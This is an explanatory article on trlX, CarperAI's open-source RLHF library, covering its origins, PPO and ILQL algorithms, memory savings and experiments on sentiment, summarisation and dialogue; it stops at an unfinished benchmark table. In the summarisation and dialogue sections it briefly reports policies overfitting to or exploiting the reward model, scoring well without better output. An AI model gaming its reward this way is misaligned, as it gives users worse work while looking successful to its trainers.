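# trlX: CarperAI's library for training large language models with human feedback

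## Human feedback training and the origin of trlX

trlX is an open-source Python library for fine-tuning large language models with reinforcement learning. CarperAI, a research lab that Louis Castricato founded within the open research collective EleutherAI, released it in October 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT made the underlying technique famous. That technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): training a model to produce outputs that people prefer. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic already practised it, mostly on models that they kept to themselves. CarperAI wanted outsiders to be able to do the same with models of several billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Its developers last changed the code in January 2024, so trlX now belongs to the history of the field.

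### Training on human preferences

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but this training does not favour a helpful or truthful continuation over a merely plausible one. An objective that does so is hard to write by hand because what makes a text good is subjective and depends on context, as Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* points out. Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE only compare a text with a reference text by simple rules. RLHF uses people's judgements in place of a handwritten objective. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) divides the standard method into three stages.

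The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers train the pretrained model further on example outputs, such as good answers to questions, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The resulting model already does the task passably.

Next comes the reward model. Annotators look at two texts written for the same prompt and choose the better one. They compare instead of giving marks because different people's marks do not line up with one another. Developers then take a language model, often the SFT model itself, swap the layer that outputs token probabilities for one that outputs a single number, and train it to give the preferred text the higher number. For a prompt x, a preferred text y_w and a rejected text y_l, the quantity to minimise is

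−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the preferred text scores 2 and the rejected one 1. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round the loss rises to about 1.31, and training pushes them back. Only the difference counts, so the scores have no natural zero, and developers often shift them so that the SFT model's outputs average zero. Hugging Face put the usual requirement at about 50,000 labelled preference samples, which was still more than most academic labs could afford.

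In the last stage the language model becomes the policy, a rule for choosing the next token. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this tends to go wrong. The reward model is only a rough stand-in for human judgement, and the policy can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and subtract a KL penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from it. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) In a common form, the reward for a response y is

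R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is a sum over tokens. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, that token contributes log 2, about 0.69, which lowers the reward by about 0.07 when β is 0.1. The training program gets the reference probabilities by running the policy's text through the reference model, which generates no text itself.

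### Fresh text or a fixed dataset

This kind of training is online, meaning that the policy learns from texts it generates during training. Generating these texts, a step called the rollout, is slow because a language model writes one token at a time. In *trlX*, their paper on the library, developers Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) call the rollout the most computationally demanding part of online training. They say it can take up to ten times as long as a combined forward and backward pass, the computation behind a single learning step. Each new text also needs a pass through the reward model.

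Offline training instead learns from a fixed, scored dataset. It needs no rollouts, and if the scores come directly from human labels, it needs no reward model either. The drawback is that the policy's own outputs aren't scored during training, so if it starts making a new kind of mistake, it never receives a low score for it.

trlX supports both, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as its main online algorithm and Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) as its offline one. The README file of the code repository, CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, has a one-line example of each. In the online example the user passes in a function that counts how often the word "cats" occurs in each text, and the small model GPT-2 earns reward for writing it. In the offline example the user passes in two finished texts, "dolphins" with a score of 1 and "geese" with a score of 100. A real user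 would replace the word count with a reward model, and the two words with thousands of human-rated texts.

### Why size was the obstacle

Little of this was new in 2022, but outsiders lacked a way to do it with large models. The main difficulty was memory, because PPO needs several models loaded at once. Havrilla and colleagues count three: the policy, the reference model and a reward model of similar size. Santacroce and colleagues count at least four because they include a critic, which estimates how much reward a response will earn so that the algorithm can compare the actual reward with that estimate. In trlX the critic can share layers with the policy, so the count depends partly on how a library builds its models.

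A frozen copy of GPT-J, EleutherAI's model with 6 billion parameters, needs only its weights, which take 2 bytes each as 16-bit numbers. Training the model takes much more memory. For each weight, the program also stores a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next change, and two running averages used by Adam, the usual optimizer. DeepSpeed's *Memory Requirements*, part of the manual for Microsoft's library for large-scale training, gives the sizes of the weights, gradients and averages, and *Infra Math for LLM Training* (2025) adds them up to 16 bytes per parameter at full 32-bit precision.

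| Held in GPU memory | Bytes per parameter | At 6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy, 16-bit weights | 2 | 12 GB |
| Trained model: 32-bit weights | 4 | 24 GB |
| Trained model: gradients | 4 | 24 GB |
| Trained model: Adam's two averages | 8 | 48 GB |
| Trained model in total | 16 | 96 GB |

Most developers train in mixed precision, doing much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, but this often still takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The 16-bit weights and gradients take 2 bytes each, a 32-bit master copy of the weights takes 4, and Adam's optimizer state takes 8.

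Havrilla and colleagues ran their experiments on A100 cards with 80 GB of memory each. The policy alone needs 96 GB, so it does not fit on one card. The frozen reference and reward models bring the total to 120 GB, and a separately trained critic the same size as the policy would bring it to 216 GB. These figures exclude activations, the intermediate results of the computation, which take more memory as the texts get longer and more of them are processed together.

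Santacroce and colleagues estimated that full PPO would need about 220 GB for Llama 7B, a slightly larger model, with nearly half of that going to activations. They scaled this figure up from smaller runs because they thought the full version too expensive to try. It is close to 216 GB only by coincidence. They allow only about 112 GB for the models themselves, less than the 16-byte rule would give for two trained models of that size, so the two calculations evidently rest on different assumptions. By either calculation, PPO needs more than one card. Santacroce and colleagues estimated that it takes over three times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning.

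At 20 billion parameters, the policy needs 320 GB, which is all the memory of four 80 GB GPUs. In Interconnects' early 2024 podcast *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, Castricato recalled that the team typically used about 100 GPUs for models of 70 to 100 billion parameters. A library for models of this size has to split them across many GPUs, train only a small part of the weights, or do both.

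### From TRL to trlX

OpenAI published the first RLHF code for language models in 2019, written in Google's TensorFlow. Leandro von Werra rebuilt the method in PyTorch, which most researchers came to prefer, as Transformer Reinforcement Learning (TRL), a small-scale library for tuning the sentiment of generated text. Castricato tried PPO in 2021 for research on models that critique and revise text, and told Interconnects that TRL was by then abandoned and "very buggy".

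Castricato and Alex Havrilla forked TRL, copying its code to develop it separately. Castricato said they initially wanted only to add support for DeepSpeed, which spreads a model's training over several GPUs, and then merge their changes back into TRL. But they came to think that engineers at a company or a lab would need a full rewrite, and they designed one around EleutherAI's own GPU cluster. Castricato said it was intended for a company that already had a thousand GPUs and an engineering team.

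Accounts of trlX's origin differ. In a December 2022 Hugging Face post, Castricato, Havrilla, von Werra and Nathan Lambert, a group that included people from both projects, wrote that trlX "originated as a fork of TRL". In the README, CarperAI described trlX as "designed from the ground up" and thanked von Werra for TRL, "a library that initially inspired this repo". A library can be inspired by another without copying its code, as a fork does.

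The repository's history suggests, but does not prove, that trlX began as a fork of TRL. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects, counts 337 commits (saved changes) to trlX by 57 contributors. It lists 36 commits under the name "leandro" and 4 under "Leandro von Werra", together about 12 per cent. These commits could have come from TRL if trlX's developers copied its history along with its code. Von Werra could also have worked on trlX directly, and the list has no dates that could rule this out. Ecosyste.ms also records that GitHub, which hosts the code, does not classify trlX as a fork. This is only weak evidence against a fork, because GitHub applies the label only to copies made with its own fork function, and anyone can upload a copied history to a new repository.

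The commit list, the joint post and Castricato's first-hand account together leave little doubt that trlX began as a fork of TRL, though the commit list alone would not be enough to establish this. The README's wording fits the library as it stood after the rewrite. A count of commits cannot show how much of von Werra's code survived the rewrite.

### CarperAI and its backers

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted to build a public replica of OpenAI's GPT-3. They released a series of open models, the largest of which was GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters. In October 2022, Phang, Bradley and colleagues wrote in *EleutherAI* that the collective had recently "spun up" CarperAI as a lab for RLHF. They also thanked the companies that had given money or computing power, including Stability AI, the startup behind the image generator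 Stable Diffusion.

Sources differ on who CarperAI belonged to. In its first announcement, CarperAI called itself EleutherAI's newest lab. EleutherAI's retrospective on its second year listed Castricato among members who had left to start their own organisations. Habib, in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, called CarperAI a subsidiary of Stability AI. Castricato's account reconciles most of this: the lab grew up around EleutherAI's cluster and joined Stability AI shortly afterwards, and Castricato returned to EleutherAI in the summer of 2023. The trlX paper of December 2023 still listed both CarperAI and Stability AI as affiliations for three of its authors.

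The trlX GitHub repository dates from 3 October 2022, and CarperAI released the library that month. CarperAI described it as the first public implementation of RLHF able to train models with billions of parameters. TRL and OpenAI's code were already public, so the claim to be first depends on the size of the models.

### The planned instruction-following model

A week after the release, CarperAI announced a much larger project, an open language model that would follow instructions like OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI had found that people preferred the outputs of its RLHF models to those of models 100 times larger without such training, but it offered these RLHF models only through a paid interface. According to TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models*, CarperAI made the announcement on a Wednesday, two days after Stability AI disclosed that it had raised $101 million.

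EleutherAI and Multi, a business automation startup, were to train the model. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and Humanloop, which made software for adapting models to feedback, would collect the human judgements, and Hugging Face would host the trained model. Habib, Humanloop's chief executive, said the model would have 70 billion parameters and be trained from scratch on Stability AI's supercomputer. The dataset was to be "chinchilla-optimal", or large enough to make the best use of the computing budget. Under the rule DeepMind had worked out with its model Chinchilla, that meant roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or about 1.4 trillion tokens. The model would have been three and a half times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B.

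One line of the announcement described the model as though it had already been trained with RLHF. The rest was in the future tense, and The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3* reported that the team was still looking for volunteers.

The model seems never to have been released. When Havrilla and colleagues presented trlX in December 2023, they wrote that the library could train models of 70 billion parameters and more, but the models they evaluated had at most 20 billion and were built on existing base models such as Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. No announcement of a release or cancellation by CarperAI or its partners has been found, so the project most likely lapsed without one.

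## Sentiment tuning and the two algorithms, PPO and ILQL

trlX's developers kept TRL's original task, sentiment tuning, as one of their standard examples: making GPT-2 write film reviews that sound positive. It is a convenient exercise because a classifier can score the reviews without human help, and because the same set of reviews suits both PPO and ILQL.

### One function, two kinds of training

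Users start every kind of training through one function, trlx.train, and the arguments they pass determine which kind they get. According to trlX's *API*, online training needs a list of prompts and a reward function, and offline training needs finished texts, passed as samples, with their scores, passed as rewards. Stripped of their settings, the two calls look like this:

```
trlx.train("lvwerra/gpt2-imdb", prompts=["The movie was"], reward_fn=positive_score)

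trlx.train("gpt2", samples=["A wonderful film", "A dull film"], rewards=[1, 0])
```

In the first call, positive_score stands for a sentiment classifier. The one in trlX's *Examples* was trained on the IMDB dataset, a large collection of film reviews. In the code in Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, the classifier returns a positive and a negative score for each text, and the reward function keeps the positive one. The starting model is a GPT-2 that was already fine-tuned on IMDB reviews with supervised learning, so it can write reviews before PPO begins, and PPO only has to change their tone.

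The second call uses the IMDB reviews themselves, labeled 1 if positive and 0 if negative. A supervised version of the example trains only on the positive reviews. This is simpler, but the model can't learn what to avoid from the negative reviews, while offline reinforcement learning can use both.

### PPO: learning from the model's own reviews

PPO begins with a rollout, in which the model completes prompts such as "The movie was". trlX scores the resulting reviews with the classifier, computes the KL penalty and stores the results for the learning step. Havrilla and colleagues found that dividing the scores by a running estimate of their standard deviation improved performance significantly, provided they did not also subtract the mean.

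The strength of the KL penalty can change during training. Havrilla and colleagues list a coefficient of 0.01 and a "target KL" of 6. trlX's *Configs* describes the target as a value for the coefficient, but that would mean raising the penalty six-hundredfold. The target is more likely a value for the divergence, with the coefficient rising when the divergence is above 6 and falling when it is below.

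A review gets one score from the classifier, although the policy chose dozens of tokens to write it. PPO therefore has to estimate how much each token helped, and it uses the critic for this. In trlX the critic can be as small as one extra output layer, or head, on the policy. At each position t it gives a value V_t, the reward it expects from there to the end of the text. The first step is to calculate how much better or worse things look after each token:

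δ_t = R_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

R_t is the reward received at token t. In the usual arrangement every token carries its share of the KL penalty, and the last token also carries the classifier's score. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The advantage of a token then combines its own δ with those of the tokens after it:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ controls how much weight this sum gives to later δs. Havrilla and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ to 0.95. Suppose the policy writes three tokens, the classifier scores the text 0.9, and the critic's values before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Without the KL penalty, the three δs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The first token's advantage is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.9025 × 0.1, or about 0.38. It would be 0.1 with λ at 0, which is the critic's second value minus its first, and 0.4 with λ at 1, which is the final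 score minus the critic's first value.

trlX then normalises the advantages across the batch. An advantage of 2 after this step means that the token did two standard deviations better than the batch average.

The policy update uses the ratio ρ between the probability the policy gives a token now and the probability it gave that token during the rollout. For each token, PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

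where ε is the clip range and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. Say the policy gave "wonderful" a probability of 0.2 during the rollout and gives it 0.3 now, so that ρ is 1.5. With an advantage of 2 and a clip range of 0.2, the first product is 3.0. The second is 1.2 × 2, or 2.4, and PPO takes the smaller one. Making "wonderful" still more likely would leave the objective at 2.4, so this token stops pushing the weights in that direction.

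Taking the minimum matters when a token turns out to be bad. With the same ratio and an advantage of −2, the products are −3.0 and −2.4. PPO keeps the lower value, −3.0, so training still pushes the token's probability back down.

Clipping is necessary because PPO uses each batch more than once; Havrilla and colleagues made four passes over each. All the ratios equal 1 at the first update, but they spread out as the policy changes, and the stored texts become less representative of what it would now generate. Clipping limits the policy's drift within a batch, while the KL penalty limits it over the whole of training.

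PPO also trains the critic to predict the rewards that followed. trlX adds the critic's loss to the policy's loss with an adjustable weight, and it has a separate clip range for the critic's predictions.

The example's clip range of 0.2 is the value in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which warns that ratios such as 2.0 or 0.1 mean the updates are too drastic. It is not confirmed as trlX's default, because trlX's documentation defines the setting without giving a default and the PPO settings that Havrilla and colleagues published don't include a clip range.

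### ILQL: learning from labelled reviews

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced ILQL, which adapts implicit Q-learning, an existing offline algorithm, to text. ILQL learns to estimate two quantities from a fixed dataset. Q(h, a) is the expected total reward if token a follows the text h and good choices come after it. V(h) is the expected total reward from h before the next token is chosen. The difference Q − V is the token's advantage.

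The Q-learning loss connects each token to the one after it:

L_Q = ( R(h, a) + γV(h′) − Q(h, a) )²

where h′ is the text after adding a. Take a positive review whose label of 1 counts as the reward for its last token. Training moves Q for that token towards 1, and V just before it rises too. This V is part of the target for the previous token, so the credit works its way back to the start of the review. In a LoRA test of ILQL on the sentiment task, Havrilla and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and the maximum length to 64 tokens. Over that length, discounting shrinks a final reward of 1 to about 0.53 by the first token.

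V should reflect the best next token, not the average one, because the trained model will be free to choose. But taking the highest Q over the whole vocabulary would be risky. Most tokens never follow h in the data, and their Q values may be badly wrong. ILQL avoids this with an expectile loss, which looks only at tokens in the dataset:

L_V = |τ − 1(Q̂ < V)| · (Q̂ − V)²

Q̂ is a slowly updated copy of Q, which makes training more stable because Q and V are each trained using the other's estimates. The term 1(Q̂ < V) equals 1 when Q̂ is below V and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, overestimates and underestimates count equally, and V settles at the average Q̂. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q̂ among the tokens in the data.

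Snell and colleagues illustrate the need for this with film reviews. Good reviews tend to begin "The movie was" and bad ones "The movie wasn't", but the best also begin "The movie wasn't". Suppose every text that begins "The movie was" scores 0.7. Of those that begin "The movie wasn't", nine in ten score 0 and one in ten scores 1, depending on the next token. With τ at 0.5, V after "The movie wasn't" is 0.1, so the model should avoid that opening. With τ at 0.99, V is about 0.92, because a model that can choose the next token can reach the texts scoring 1. Havrilla and colleagues used 0.7 in their LoRA test, which favours better tokens but gives a V of only about 0.21 in this example, well short of the maximum of 1.

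A third term handles tokens that the data do not cover:

L_CQL = −log[ e^{Q(h, a)} / Σ_{a′} e^{Q(h, a′)} ]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The term is the ordinary next-token loss applied to Q values, and it raises Q for the token in the dataset relative to all other tokens. Researchers call it a conservatism term because it lowers the model's value estimates for choices that don't appear in the dataset. Snell and colleagues found that almost any small weight below 1 worked.

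These losses produce estimates of value but no text. To write, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a language model π_β on the dataset in the ordinary supervised way, then adjusted its probabilities at each token:

π(a | h) ∝ π_β(a | h) · exp( β(Q(h, a) − V(h)) )

The β in the exponent sets how strongly the advantages steer the text and is separate from the KL penalty coefficient. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "dull" a probability of 0.6 and "wonderful" 0.4, with advantages of −1 and +1. With β at 1, multiplying these probabilities by e⁻¹ and e¹ gives about 0.22 and 1.09. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.17 for "dull" and 0.83 for "wonderful". At β = 4, the value in the LoRA test, "wonderful" would get more than 99.9 per cent.

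Snell and colleagues found negative examples useful in a closely related task. A model they trained with ILQL on both toxic and non-toxic comments produced fewer toxic comments than one trained with supervised fine-tuning on only the non-toxic comments.

### What trlX changed in ILQL

Snell and colleagues used three transformers, all based on the small version of GPT-2. One was the supervised language model, another estimated Q and V, and the third was the slow copy that supplies Q̂. Using three transformers takes a lot of memory at 20 billion parameters. trlX's source code has one transformer with several heads: the usual one for token probabilities, one for V, and normally two for Q. Only the Q heads have slow copies. As in the original design, trlX uses the lower of the two Q estimates to guard against overestimation. In the README, CarperAI suggests using one Q head if memory is short.

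trlX also trains the language model differently. It multiplies the ordinary next-token loss by exp(β(Q̂ − V)), so tokens with high advantages count for more. With β at 0.5, a token with an advantage of +1 gets a weight of about 1.65 and one with −1 gets about 0.61. Snell and colleagues had rejected this kind of weighting because they found it "somewhat unstable" on language models, probably because the weights make the gradients vary so much.

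trlX sets β separately for training and sampling. If the training β is zero, every weight equals 1 and the language head gets ordinary supervised training. If it is above zero, the advantages affect both what the language head learns and which tokens are chosen. By default, trlX's sampler adds the advantages and then keeps only the 20 highest-scoring tokens. Users need this sampler to get the full effect of ILQL, since a standard one would use the language head alone.

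### Sharing layers and training fewer weights

PPO's memory problem remains even on this task if users replace GPT-2 with a model that has billions of parameters. trlX has two main ways to reduce memory use, which users can combine.

A Hydra model avoids storing a full second copy of the policy as the reference model. Text passes once through frozen lower layers, then through two versions of the upper layers. Training updates the policy's version. The other, which trlX's *RL Models* calls the "frozen upper trunk", supplies the reference probabilities for the KL penalty. The user chooses how many layers to leave trainable.

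At the byte counts given earlier, a fully trainable policy of 6 billion parameters and its reference model take 108 GB. Freezing the lower half of the policy and sharing it with the reference model cuts the total by 44 per cent, to 60 GB. The trainable half takes 48 GB, and the shared layers and the reference model's own upper half take 6 GB each. These figures exclude activations and the reward model.

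LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes all the original weights and trains small matrices beside them. It replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 1 have 8,192 together. The optimizer needs gradients and running averages only for the weights in B and A.

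Because LoRA does not alter W, the same layers can act as the policy with BA added and as the reference model without it. CarperAI's *Collapse reference+learner hydra heads when using LoRa* (2023), a feature request on GitHub, proposed using this to remove the second set of upper layers.

### The tests on sentiment

Havrilla and colleagues tested both methods on the sentiment task with models of 125 million to 20 billion parameters. They trained each for 6,000 steps of 32 texts on eight A100 GPUs. At every size, they could freeze about half the layers and still reach the maximum reward. For the larger models, freezing layers saved nearly 50 per cent of the memory, close to the 44 per cent in the rough calculation above.

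Freezing all but two layers lowered the reward somewhat, and more so for the larger models. Havrilla and colleagues speculate that large models learn most of their complex, task-specific features in the middle layers and make only small adjustments in the later ones.

With LoRA on every layer, rank 1 was enough to reach the maximum reward. At 6.9 billion parameters, this meant training 0.03 per cent of the weights, or about 2 million, and it cut memory use to a third. Memory use fell less than the number of trained weights, presumably because the frozen weights and the activations still have to be in memory. Havrilla and colleagues write that combining LoRA with layer freezing lets a single consumer graphics card handle RLHF for medium-sized models.

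Both methods may also help by limiting how much a model can change. In the ILQL test on a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the language loss soon levelled off with LoRA, but kept falling, almost in steps, when all weights were trainable. A loss that falls in steps often means that a model is memorising texts as they repeat, though the loss curve alone is not enough to confirm that here. Havrilla and colleagues likewise think that freezing layers and limiting the rank act as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

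Sentiment is too easy a task to show how far these savings extend. A pretrained model can already praise a film in many ways, so training mainly has to make praise more frequent. A change of rank 1 may be enough for that but far too small to teach a model to summarise a long post accurately. The classifier's positive score also cannot exceed 1, so two methods can both score close to 1 even if one writes varied reviews and the other repeats the same few words of praise. The losses from freezing all but two layers show that the task can expose a severe restriction, but it may miss a milder one.

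Havrilla and colleagues report that on other tasks, which they call "less toy problems", freezing layers kept the policy closer to the starting model and made training more stable, sometimes enough to do without the KL penalty. In some cases a partly frozen model achieved higher reward than a fully trainable one.

LoRA was also tested with ILQL on a dialogue dataset. A model with 6.9 billion parameters reached its maximum reward in 58 minutes with LoRA and 286 minutes without it, both on 16 GPUs, and the reward was slightly higher with LoRA (−1.68 against −1.77). At 20 billion parameters, LoRA on the last eight layers took 28 minutes on 16 GPUs, while full training took 156 minutes on 32 GPUs, and the rewards were almost equal. The LoRA runs used a different learning rate, which may account for some of the speed-up. Even so, these results are better evidence for LoRA than the sentiment test,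 because answering questions helpfully takes more than a change of tone.

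## Summaries, dialogue assistants and other models trained with trlX

Havrilla and colleagues tested trlX on harder tasks than film reviews by repeating two published experiments, OpenAI's on summarising Reddit posts and Anthropic's on helpful dialogue. Both companies had released their human preference data, so CarperAI could train its reward models without collecting new judgements.

### Summarising Reddit posts

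Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI's models on such posts. They hired people to choose between pairs of summaries, and kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would influence these judges less. The judges preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times the size 43 per cent of the time.

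CarperAI used about 117,000 of the posts for supervised fine-tuning and about 93,000 comparisons for the reward model. Havrilla and colleagues trained policies of 440 million to 20 billion parameters, all with the same reward model, which they built from GPT-J. The reward model was trained with a slightly modified version of the pairwise loss described earlier. OpenAI's loss compares one score for each whole summary. In the code that Weights & Biases published, the model scores the text at every token, and the loss averages the comparison over all positions from the first token where the two summaries differ. PPO uses only the score at the end of the text.

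Raw scores vary a lot from post to post, so CarperAI subtracted the score of the human-written summary of the same post:

r_norm(x, y) = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

Suppose the reward model gives 3 to the policy's summary of a clear post and 2.5 to the human summary. For a rambling post, it gives 0.5 and −0.5. The policy's summary of the clear post has the higher raw score, but after subtracting the human summary's score, it gets 0.5 and the policy's summary of the rambling post gets 1.0. Stiennon and colleagues had made a simpler correction, shifting all scores by the same constant so that the human summaries averaged zero.

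CarperAI's version subtracts an amount from the reward that depends only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced an alternative to PPO, proves that such a change does not affect which policy is best under a KL penalty. The subtraction can still make the learning signal less noisy.

The KL penalty is then subtracted from the normalised score. Havrilla and colleagues give its coefficient as 0.005 in their account of the experiment and 0.01 in their list of settings, and they call it important for summarisation. They trained only the top eight layers. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx* documents an early GPT-J run in which CarperAI used the validation posts as PPO prompts and chose the final model by its mean reward on the same posts, so this selection method could not detect a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model on them.

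For ILQL, Havrilla and colleagues labelled the summaries +1 or −1. They started from the pretrained model because starting from the SFT model brought little benefit.

PPO slightly lowered the ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with the human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same. This is to be expected, because SFT trains a model to imitate those summaries, while PPO rewards whatever the judges preferred. Havrilla and colleagues refer to a table of the scores in their appendix, but the published appendix does not include it.

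Human judges, however, preferred PPO's summaries to those of the same-sized SFT model more than 70 per cent of the time at 6 and 20 billion parameters. ILQL did slightly less well against SFT. Its summaries were shorter than both PPO's and SFT's, but judges often preferred them to SFT's because they covered the key points better.

### Are the results comparable to OpenAI's?

Havrilla and colleagues write that trlX's models beat their baselines "at rates comparable to the original works". But for summarisation, their 70 per cent is a win rate over an SFT model, while the OpenAI figure they plot beside it is a win rate over human-written summaries.

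CarperAI's result can be roughly converted into a win rate over the human summaries by assuming that its SFT model would beat them 43 per cent of the time, like OpenAI's large supervised model, and that the odds of winning multiply along a chain of comparisons, as they do in the pairwise loss. The odds are then 43/57 × 70/30, or about 1.76, which is a win rate of 64 per cent. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model won about 70 per cent of the time. The results could be fairly close, but this depends on a guess about how good CarperAI's SFT model was.

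Summary length also complicates the comparison. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models had learned to write longer summaries, and that correcting for this lowered the win rate from about 70 to about 65 per cent. Havrilla and colleagues do not report correcting for length, so it may account for some of PPO's advantage, although it cannot explain why judges liked ILQL's short summaries.

Havrilla and colleagues also do not state how many annotators they used, how many comparisons the annotators made or the margin of error. A win rate of 70 per cent would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way with 100 comparisons, and about 3 with 1,000.

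*Direct Preference Optimization* offers a partial outside check, because its summarisation experiments started from CarperAI's GPT-J SFT model. Volunteers, mostly Stanford students, preferred PPO's summaries to SFT's in 57 per cent of 122 judgements. The margin of error is about 9 points, so the result is compatible with no advantage, and even the top of the range, 66 per cent, is below CarperAI's 70 per cent. PPO also won 57 per cent against the human-written summaries, the comparison OpenAI used, with GPT-4 as the judge. The paper does not name the code behind this PPO model, so the weaker result may reflect a different implementation or different settings. It still suggests that PPO does not reliably reach 70 per cent from this starting model.

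### Training dialogue assistants

Each conversation in Anthropic's data ends with two possible replies from an assistant, one of which a person preferred. Havrilla and colleagues used the part of the data about helpfulness to train models of 160 million to 20 billion parameters. They began with supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred replies. They computed the loss only on the reply because they had found that training on whole dialogues did more damage to the models' other abilities.

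The best reward model, again a GPT-J, picked the reply that people preferred in about 72 per cent of test pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. More data would probably have helped, since accuracy rose by roughly 1.8 points with every additional 10,000 training comparisons.

For PPO they combined prompts from Anthropic's data with synthetic conversations written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for a total of about 200,000 prompts. Each model trained for 9,000 steps of 128 prompts, or nearly six passes over the set. If training went on too long or the KL penalty was too weak, the policy overfitted heavily to the reward model, scoring well without writing better replies. Large batches and early stopping reduced the overfitting. Even models with 6 billion parameters needed a lot of memory to train. trlX's version of the experiment for GPT-J assumes eight 80 GB GPUs, seven for training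 and one for the reward model.

ILQL was more robust to this overfitting. It was trained on the same pairs of replies, with the preferred one labelled +1 and the other −1. These labels worked better than scores from the reward model, even though scores can express how much better one reply is. Havrilla and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's mistakes. The labels always match the human preference, but the reward model ordered 72 per cent of unfamiliar pairs correctly, and its scores for the rest would teach ILQL to favour the reply that people rejected.

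At every size, annotators preferred the PPO and ILQL models' replies to those of the same-size SFT model at least 60 per cent of the time. The numbers of annotators and comparisons are again missing, which matters more here because the margin is smaller. With 100 comparisons, a 60 per cent result could barely be distinguished from a tie.

These win rates measure helpfulness in a narrow sense. Annotators were instructed to ignore harm when choosing between replies to a harmful request, because a reply that complied was "helpful" to the user. They rated harmfulness separately. A model could therefore win more often by complying more readily with dangerous requests, which the win rate alone would not reveal.

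Havrilla and colleagues also write that ILQL needs a small fraction of PPO's compute. This is plausible, since ILQL needs neither rollouts nor a reward model, but they give no PPO training time on the dialogue data, only times for ILQL with and without LoRA. Based on the times given earlier, LoRA cut the GPU time needed to reach the maximum reward at 20 billion parameters about elevenfold, from about 83 GPU-hours to 7.5.

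*Direct Preference Optimization*, an outside paper, tested a dialogue model trained with trlX and found no prompt or sampling temperature that made it perform better than an untuned Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. The model was a PPO checkpoint from trlX's dialogue example, labelled as a 6-billion-parameter Pythia. GPT-4 compared its replies with the preferred ones in Anthropic's data.

Both findings can be true. Havrilla and colleagues compared PPO with SFT, and remark that a pretrained model with a suitable prompt was already a strong competitor. PPO may have improved on a weak SFT model without beating a well-prompted base model. The checkpoint may also differ from the models in their human evaluation. Either way, beating SFT is weaker evidence of a good assistant than it first appears.

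### Could a language model replace the annotators?

Havrilla and colleagues tried two ways of producing preference data without human labellers. One was to ask text-davinci-003 which of two replies was more helpful. Its choices matched the human ones in at most 64 per cent of Anthropic's test pairs, while those of the GPT-J reward model matched in 71 per cent.

The other approach was to assume that a larger model always writes the better reply. They had models from 125 million parameters upwards answer the same prompts, ranked the replies by model size and trained reward models on the ranking. The best reward model recognised the larger model's reply over 90 per cent of the time but agreed with human preferences in only 61 per cent of pairs. The GPT-J model trained on human preferences picked the larger model's reply 78 per cent of the time. People evidently tend to prefer the replies of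 larger models, but a reward model that learns to recognise size also picks up much that people don't care about.

### Which stage of training lowers benchmark scores?

Training a model to be helpful can make it worse at other tasks, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. OpenAI had reported an alignment tax for InstructGPT, but because the InstructGPT models went through SFT before reinforcement learning, it was hard to tell which stage caused it. Havrilla and colleagues separated the effects of the two stages by also running PPO directly on pretrained models. This worked only at 6.9 and 20 billion parameters, because smaller models could not raise their reward without SFT.

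They then ran six standard benchmarks, including LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. The last column shows averages of the individual benchmark scores.

| GPT-NeoX-20B | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
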